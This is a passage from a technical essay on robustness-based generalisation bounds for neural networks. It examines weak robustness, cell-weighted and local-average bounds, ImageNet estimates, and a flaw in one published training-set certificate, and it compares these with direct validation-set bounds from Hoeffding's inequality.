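$$\min\Big\{1,\ \max\Big(0,\,1-\frac{y f(x)}{\gamma}\Big)\Big\}.$$

The ramp loss is 1 when the output has the wrong sign, and falls to 0 as the output moves a distance $\gamma$ past zero on the correct side. Its average is therefore an upper bound on the error rate. However, correct predictions with a margin below $\gamma$ also add to the training loss, and the terms with Lipschitz constants are divided by $\gamma$.

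They tested the bound on small networks that separated two classes of points in a plane. Most cells had low local constants, and a few near the decision boundary had much higher ones. The table compares their bound on the error rate with the same bound for a single cell, and with a uniform-convergence bound for all functions with a given Lipschitz constant:

| Training examples | Local bound | Single cell | Uniform convergence |
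|---|---|---|---|
| 2,560 | 1.447 | 18.4 | 39.5 |
| 10,240 | 0.903 | 7.0 | 25.7 |
| 81,920 | 0.478 | 2.9 | 16.7 |

Using local constants lowered the bound by a factor of 6 to 13. But if the two classes are equally common, only the bound for 81,920 examples is better than guessing. Hou and colleagues estimated the local constants from slopes on a fine grid, which works in two dimensions but would be impossible for images. They suggest approximation algorithms for larger problems.

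### Weak robustness

How much of the worst case does generalisation actually require? Xu and Mannor answer this with weak robustness, their condition on average losses over whole data sets. Let $L_{\hat S}(h)$ be the average loss on a data set $\hat S$ of $n$ examples. A learning method is weakly robust if there are collections $D_n$ of such data sets for which

$$\Pr\{\hat S\in D_n\}\to 1\quad\text{and}\quad\limsup_{n\to\infty}\ \max_{\hat S\in D_n}\big[L_{\hat S}(h_S)-L_S(h_S)\big]\le 0,$$

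where the probability is for a data set of $n$ new draws from $P$. The proof that this is equivalent to generalisation is short. Here a method generalises if its expected loss does not stay above its training loss as $n$ grows.

In one direction, suppose a method is weakly robust. The expected loss is the average of $L_{\hat S}(h_S)$ over new data sets $\hat S$. On data sets in $D_n$, the average loss is at most slightly above the training loss. The others add at most $M$ times their probability, which tends to 0. Any excess of the expected loss over the training loss therefore also tends to 0.

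In the other direction, suppose that the method generalises, so that its expected loss is at most slightly above its training loss. Let $D_n$ contain every data set whose average loss is at most $n^{-1/4}$ above the expected loss. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that a new data set belongs to $D_n$ tends to 1. The average loss on every data set in $D_n$ is therefore at most slightly above the training loss, so the method is weakly robust.

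The definition still contains a maximum, but $D_n$ can leave out improbable data sets, such as one made up entirely of adversarial examples, whereas the supremum within a cell covers every point, however improbable. Also, one bad example can change a data set's average loss by at most $M/n$, but it can make $\epsilon_i$ equal to $M$.

Ordinary robustness implies weak robustness if, for every $\epsilon>0$, some fixed number of cells makes the method $(K,\epsilon)$-robust. The uncertainty term then vanishes as $n$ grows, which leaves a gap of at most $\epsilon$. The reverse is false. Suppose a method always fits its training data and errs on a fraction $1/\sqrt n$ of new examples in each of 1,000 cells. Its error rate tends to 0, so it generalises and is weakly robust. But every cell with a training example also contains points the method gets wrong, so $\epsilon(S)=1$ for every $n$. With a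 million training examples, the error rate is 0.001 and the original bound is 1.037.

Robustness within cells is therefore sufficient for generalisation but not necessary. Weak robustness is both necessary and sufficient, but it doesn't give a bound for a particular network, because it concerns only the limit and one can't check it without knowing $P$.

### What an average costs

Unlike the tighter bounds, the cell-weighted bound uses local robustness levels $\epsilon_i$ that one can in principle certify without new data, because each depends only on the model, the cell and the training examples in it. The weights $n_i/n$ are also known.

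Weighting also makes certification easier. Suppose a verifier proves that the loss is constant in 950 of 1,000 cells with equal numbers of samples, and runs out of time on the other 50. Setting $\epsilon_i=1$ for those 50 keeps the bound valid and gives a cell-weighted term of 0.05. If the bound used the maximum over cells instead, a single unverified cell would make it vacuous.

Than and colleagues say that none of their three bounds can be computed exactly, partly because $P$ is unknown. The only difficulty with $\epsilon_i$ is that a cell contains too many points to check one by one. They estimate all three quantities from a separate data set, and acknowledge that their bounds are non-vacuous only empirically.

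Averages do depend on $P$. In the faulty cell, the average sensitivity is 0.1 because a tenth of new examples fall where the classifier errs. If half of them fell there, it would be 0.5 with the same classifier and cell, so the average cannot be computed from the model and the cells alone.

The training set can't be used to settle this either, because the model was fitted to it. For the lookup table, comparing training examples with each other gives an average sensitivity of 0 in every cell instead of 1.

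Than and Phan nevertheless claim a bound that holds for any trained model and can be computed from its training set alone. The penalty in the bound depends on the cell counts and the largest possible loss, but not on how the model behaves away from its training examples. For a million examples spread equally over 1,000 cells, the penalty can be about 0.49 with 98% confidence. The lookup table's true gap is 1, which exceeds this penalty, so the theorem is false as stated.

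The mistake is probably in a step of their proof that treats the model as fixed and then averages over possible models. Once we know which model came out of training, its training examples are no longer random draws from their cells. The bound of 0.3 that Than and Phan report for a large image network relies on this work, so it is not a reliable guarantee for a network trained on the same images.

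The problem is easier if the test inputs are known in advance and only their labels are hidden. *Transductive Generalization for GNNs via Optimal Transport* (2026) studies this setting for graph neural networks, which make predictions about items connected in a network. Its Lipschitz-type constants are the steepest changes between pairs of actual training and test inputs, so they come from finitely many pairs and do not depend on the space in between. The resulting bound covers only those test inputs.

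Otherwise, estimating an average requires fresh labelled examples, which we could use to measure the error rate directly. Suppose we have 10,000 of them, ten in each of 1,000 equally full cells. The weighted sum of the ten-example averages is then the average loss over all 10,000. By Hoeffding's inequality, adding 0.015 to this average gives a direct bound on the error rate. The local-average bound includes the same 0.015 for estimating the $a_i$, plus an uncertainty term of 0.037 if there were a million training examples. It is therefore a weaker guarantee than the direct test, although it can show which cells contain the errors.

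## What the terms come to on ImageNet networks

Than and colleagues estimated the original bound and their own three bounds for 20 networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet. They used 10,000 cells centred on randomly chosen validation images, and used all 50,000 validation images in place of new examples. They did this five times. The table gives the results for ResNet18, one of the weaker networks, and Swin B V2, a vision transformer and one of the stronger ones.

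| | ResNet18 | Swin B V2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original bound | 1.527 | 1.345 |
| Cell-weighted bound | 1.527 | 1.342 |
| Average-sensitivity bound | 0.917 | 0.551 |
| Local-average bound | 0.625 | 0.444 |
| Validation error | 0.302 | 0.159 |

The two bounds that average within cells are below 0.999, the error rate of random guessing among ImageNet's 1,000 classes. But even the lowest bound exceeds the validation error by about 0.3.

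Figures that Than and Phan later published for the same networks imply training errors of about 0.212 for ResNet18 and 0.064 for Swin B V2. With these, we can split the first three bounds into their parts:

| | ResNet18 | Swin B V2 |
|---|---|---|
| Training error | 0.212 | 0.064 |
| Uncertainty term | 0.315 | 0.281 |
| Within-cell term, original | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Within-cell term, cell-weighted | 1.000 | 0.997 |
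| Within-cell term, average sensitivity | 0.390 | 0.206 |

### Why nearly every cell has a robustness level of 1

Without the uncertainty term, the estimated original bound is the training error plus 1 for all 20 networks. Swin B V2 makes about half as many mistakes as ResNet18 on new images, but both have the same robustness term. The estimate can therefore be lower for a more accurate network only if its training error is lower. Training error alone predicts test error fairly well. Than and Phan found a correlation of 0.79 between the two across a set of ImageNet networks.

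Weighting the cells lowers the estimate by at most about 0.004 for any of the 20 networks. Under 0-1 loss, the weighted term is the share of training images in cells with both right and wrong predictions, so this share is at least about 99.6%. Weighting therefore helps far less here than in the example with one faulty cell in a thousand, where it made a vacuous bound useful.

Errors on the training images are enough to produce this result, because a cell with one right and one wrong training image has $\epsilon_i=1$, whatever the network does on new images. The cells contain 128 training images on average. If Swin B V2 misclassified training images at a rate of 6.4% in every cell, a cell of 128 would contain no errors with probability $0.936^{128}$, or about 0.0002. A network with identical training and test errors would get the same robustness term.

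These cells are defined without labels, and splitting them by label would still leave the bound vacuous. Splitting 10,000 regions into 1,000 classes gives 10 million cells, for which Xu and Mannor's uncertainty term is about 3.3. Using only ten regions would keep the total at 10,000 cells, but each would again contain about 128 training images, all from one class. A few cells from easy classes might contain no mistakes, but even if the network erred on only 1% of a class's training images, a cell of 128 would contain at least one error 72% of the time.

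In Than and colleagues' test on principal component analysis, the robustness term was roughly 3,000, which shows how crude the cells can be. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so if each lies between 0 and 1, the loss cannot be lower than −3,072. A change of 3,000 is therefore almost the largest possible, and requires a nearly white image and a nearly black one in the same cell.

### How far to trust the estimates

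The 50,000 validation images average only five per cell, including the image at its centre. That is far too few to find the largest change in loss among all the possible images in a cell. But a sample can only underestimate this supremum, and the estimates are already at or near the maximum of 1, so the small sample does little to weaken the conclusion that the original bound is vacuous for these networks.

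The averages are less certain. A cell's error rate estimated from five images has a standard error of about 0.16 if the true rate is 0.16. A single cell's estimate is therefore nearly useless, but most of these random errors cancel in a weighted sum over thousands of cells. The overall averages are probably accurate to within about 0.01, provided that the validation images fall into the cells in roughly the same proportions as the training images.

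(Using validation images as centres creates a small complication. A cell that attracts few images may contain no validation image except its own centre, and the centre is not a random draw from the cell. A cleaner test would leave the centres out of the estimates.)

### What the averages measure

The average-sensitivity term looks like new information about how a network behaves within cells, but one can predict it from two error rates. If the training error $t$ and the error on new images $a$ are the same in every cell, then the training error and average sensitivity together come to $a+2t(1-a)$. Using each network's overall error rates gives:

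| | ResNet18 | Swin B V2 |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted from the two error rates | 0.599 | 0.267 |
| Estimated from the images | 0.602 | 0.270 |

The predictions are within about 0.003 of the estimates, so the average-sensitivity bound seems to give almost no information about these networks beyond their training and validation errors. It also combines those errors poorly, because it counts the training error almost twice. For ResNet18, $2t(1-a)$ adds about 0.30 to an error rate of about 0.30.

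The local-average bound is lower because it does not contain the training error. Without its uncertainty term, the bound is 0.310 for ResNet18 and 0.163 for Swin B V2, close to their validation errors of 0.302 and 0.159. A bound that leaves out the training error cannot explain why a low training error leads to a low test error.

Nearly all the looseness in the local-average bound comes from the uncertainty term. Kawaguchi and colleagues' version of that term is between 0.28 and 0.32 here. Replacing it with Xu and Mannor's version, which is about 0.10, would lower the bound for Swin B V2 from 0.444 to about 0.27.

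Using fewer cells would lower it further. With 200 cells, Xu and Mannor's term is 0.015 and the bound is about 0.17. With one cell, the term is 0.003 and the bound is about 0.16. But if there is only one cell, its local average loss is the expected loss, and the bound reduces to

$$L_P(h)\le L_P(h)+0.003.$$

This is a tautology, true of any network. The local-average bound gets tighter as it approaches this tautology, so a low value doesn't show that the theory has explained anything.

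### A bound from the validation images alone

The same 50,000 validation images give a much better guarantee without any cells. For a network that did not depend on those images, Hoeffding's inequality with $\delta=0.01$ gives

$$L_P(h)\le \text{validation error}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln 100}{100{,}000}}\approx\text{validation error}+0.007.$$

The bound is 0.309 for ResNet18 and 0.166 for Swin B V2. Covering all 20 networks at once means replacing $\ln 100$ with $\ln 2{,}000$, which raises the penalty only to 0.009. An exact calculation for counts of right and wrong answers would be slightly tighter.

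If the validation images were distributed among the cells like the training images, the same allowance for sampling error would raise the local-average bound for Swin B V2 to about 0.451.

Both calculations assume that the validation images played no part in choosing the networks. But researchers have compared ImageNet networks on this set for years, and their developers probably used it to choose among designs and training settings. That would make the validation error somewhat too low. This reuse affects the local averages just as much, so it is no reason to prefer the bounds with cells.

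A bound calculated from the training set would be more interesting, because it could save labelled data and might identify what makes a network generalise. Two later proposals are attempts to get closer to such a bound.

### Counting stable and unstable samples

In June 2026, Nuhu and colleagues published a bound that scales the robustness term in each region according to how many stable and unstable samples the region contains. They tested it on a range of robust networks trained on ImageNet and report that it was non-vacuous in every case, tighter than all existing bounds, and close to the networks' measured performance.

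Multiplying a region's robustness level by its share of unstable samples is attractive because it would reduce the region's contribution. If 32 of a region's 128 samples were unstable, its contribution would fall from 1 to 0.25.

Whether this kind of discount is valid depends on how a stable sample is defined. If the loss must be the same everywhere in the region, counting brings no improvement under 0-1 loss, because any mix of right and wrong predictions makes all 128 samples unstable.

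More samples would count as stable under a weaker condition, such as the network giving the same answer after any small change to the image. About three quarters of the training images met this condition for Zhang and colleagues' adversarially trained ResNet18.

But stability close to the training samples doesn't limit errors elsewhere in the region. A classifier could be right within a tiny distance of every training image and wrong everywhere else. All its training samples would be stable in this sense, yet it would err on almost every new image. A valid bound based on the weaker condition therefore needs something else to cover the rest of each region, such as a proof that the small neighbourhoods cover nearly all new images, or an estimate from labelled images not used in training. The first is implausible for photographs, which are usually far apart, and the second means the bound must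 again be compared with a direct test.

Good results on real networks can't settle this question, because a formula can exceed the true error of every network in an experiment without being a valid bound.

### A certificate from the training set alone

Than and Phan go further and drop the sensitivity term altogether. Their main bound, in the 2026 revision of their paper, is the training loss plus a penalty that anyone can calculate from the cell counts:

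$$M\sqrt{\left[\frac{c}{2n}+\frac{c^2}{2}\sum_i\Big(\frac{n_i}{n}\Big)^2+c^2\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\ln\frac{2K}{\delta}}\,\right]\ln\frac{1}{\delta_1}}\;+\;U.$$

Here $c$ is a constant slightly above 1, $U$ is the simpler uncertainty term from Kawaguchi and colleagues, and the stated confidence is $1-\delta_1-\delta$. The sum of squares measures how unevenly the training images fill the cells. With 200 cells, it is 1/200 if every cell holds the same number of images and 1 if one cell holds them all.

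They calculated the bound for 30 ImageNet networks with 200 cells and 95% confidence, using three ways of choosing the cells. The first picks random points in the space of images as centres. The second picks random centres among the features that a trained ResNet18 computes from an image. The third groups the validation images into clusters and uses the cluster centres. The penalties were 0.367, 0.320 and 0.265, so the clusters gave the best results. The table shows four networks:

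| Network | Training error | Validation error | Bound, random centres | Bound, clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG13 | 18.5% | 30.1% | 55.1% | 44.9% |
| ResNet50 V1 | 13.1% | 23.9% | 49.8% | 39.6% |
| Swin B V2 | 6.4% | 15.9% | 43.0% | 32.9% |
| ViT L 16 V1 | 3.5% | 20.3% | 40.1% | 30.0% |

ViT L 16 V1, a large vision transformer, has the lowest bound of all 30 networks, and the certificate of 0.3 comes from it. But 18 of the other 29 have a lower validation error. The bound ranks networks by training error alone, because the penalty for a given set of cells is the same for every network. In Than and Phan's comparison, the bound and the training error have the same correlation with test error, 0.7899.

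(Nine of the published rows seem to break this pattern for the second and third sets of cells. The numbers fit exactly if one matches each of them with the training error of a different network in the table, so some rows have probably changed places. The lowest bound is not affected.)

Using clusters instead of random centres to define the cells lowers every bound by about ten percentage points because it spreads the images more evenly across them. The bounds would fall by the same amount for a network that had learned nothing, so the improvement gives no further information about the network.

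A lookup table already shows that such a penalty cannot be valid for every trained model, and real networks can provide another counterexample. Suppose each ImageNet photograph receives a random label from the 1,000 classes, and new examples are labelled in the same way. No classifier can then have an error rate below 99.9% on new examples. Networks like these can memorise random labels, so suppose one reaches a training error of 5%. The photographs fall into the same cells as before, so the penalty is still 0.265 and the bound is 31.5%, well below the true error rate. The training examples are independent and the loss lies between 0 and 1, the only two conditions that Than and Phan require.

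### Where the proof fails

Than and Phan's treatment of the frequency part is valid for a trained model. The error is in the within-cell part, where they need to show that the average loss on the training images in a cell is close to the local average loss $a_i$.

They first hold the model and the cell counts fixed, and treat the training images in each cell as independent random draws from that cell. The expected training loss in the cell is then $a_i$, and standard inequalities limit how far the actual training loss can be from $a_i$. They then average the result over possible models and counts.

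The proof's first step is wrong for a model that depends on the training images. Suppose a cell contains 1,000 equally likely images and the training set includes ten of them. A lookup table is right on those ten and wrong on the other 990, so a fresh draw from the cell has an expected loss of 0.99. But fixing the table also fixes which ten images were in the training set, so the average training loss is 0, while the proof sets its expected value to 0.99.

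The published proof requires the model to be independent of the images in one line and fitted to them in another. Averaging over models that are independent of the training set would make the images independent draws, but the result would no longer apply to the trained model, which depends on them.

Than and Phan keep the cells independent of the training set, for example by clustering validation images. This prevents the cells from being fitted around the training images, but the trained network still depends on the training images.

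They also prove a more detailed bound that contains the local average losses, but only in the uncertainty term. With 200 cells and the ImageNet training set, the part that contains them is at most about 0.06, even for a model that is wrong on every new image. The same lookup table therefore violates this bound too.

The local losses help the detailed bound predict which networks perform well. When Than and Phan estimated them from validation images, the resulting bound had a correlation of 0.99 with test error. One component, a weighted sum of the local errors, had a correlation of 0.986 across six networks. But this sum was 10 to 12 times the test error for all six, so it is close to a rescaled test error. When they estimated the uncertainty term from the training set instead, its correlation fell to 0.79, about the same as the training error's.

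None of the 30 networks violates the main bound, but this is weak evidence for it. Their training and validation errors differ by at most about 0.17, so a bound equal to the training error plus any constant above 0.17 would also have held for all 30.

### What remains valid

The conditioning step is correct if the model does not depend on the examples used to calculate the bound, as when it is fixed in advance or trained on separate data. Hoeffding's inequality applies in the same cases and is much tighter. With 1,281,167 examples, its penalty at 95% confidence is about 0.001, compared with 0.265 from the cell-based formula.

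A held-out version of the bound for the trained ImageNet networks would compute the loss and the cell counts on the validation set instead of the training set. With only 50,000 images and 200 cells, the penalty from Than and Phan's formula is at least 0.88. For ViT L 16 V1, whose validation error is 0.203, the bound is therefore above 1. Hoeffding's inequality gives a bound of 0.209 from the same images.

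The direct test is also faster to run. Than and Phan needed 58 hours on one graphics processor to compute the training loss of a network with 645 million parameters. At the same speed, running the network on the 50,000 validation images would take a little over two hours.
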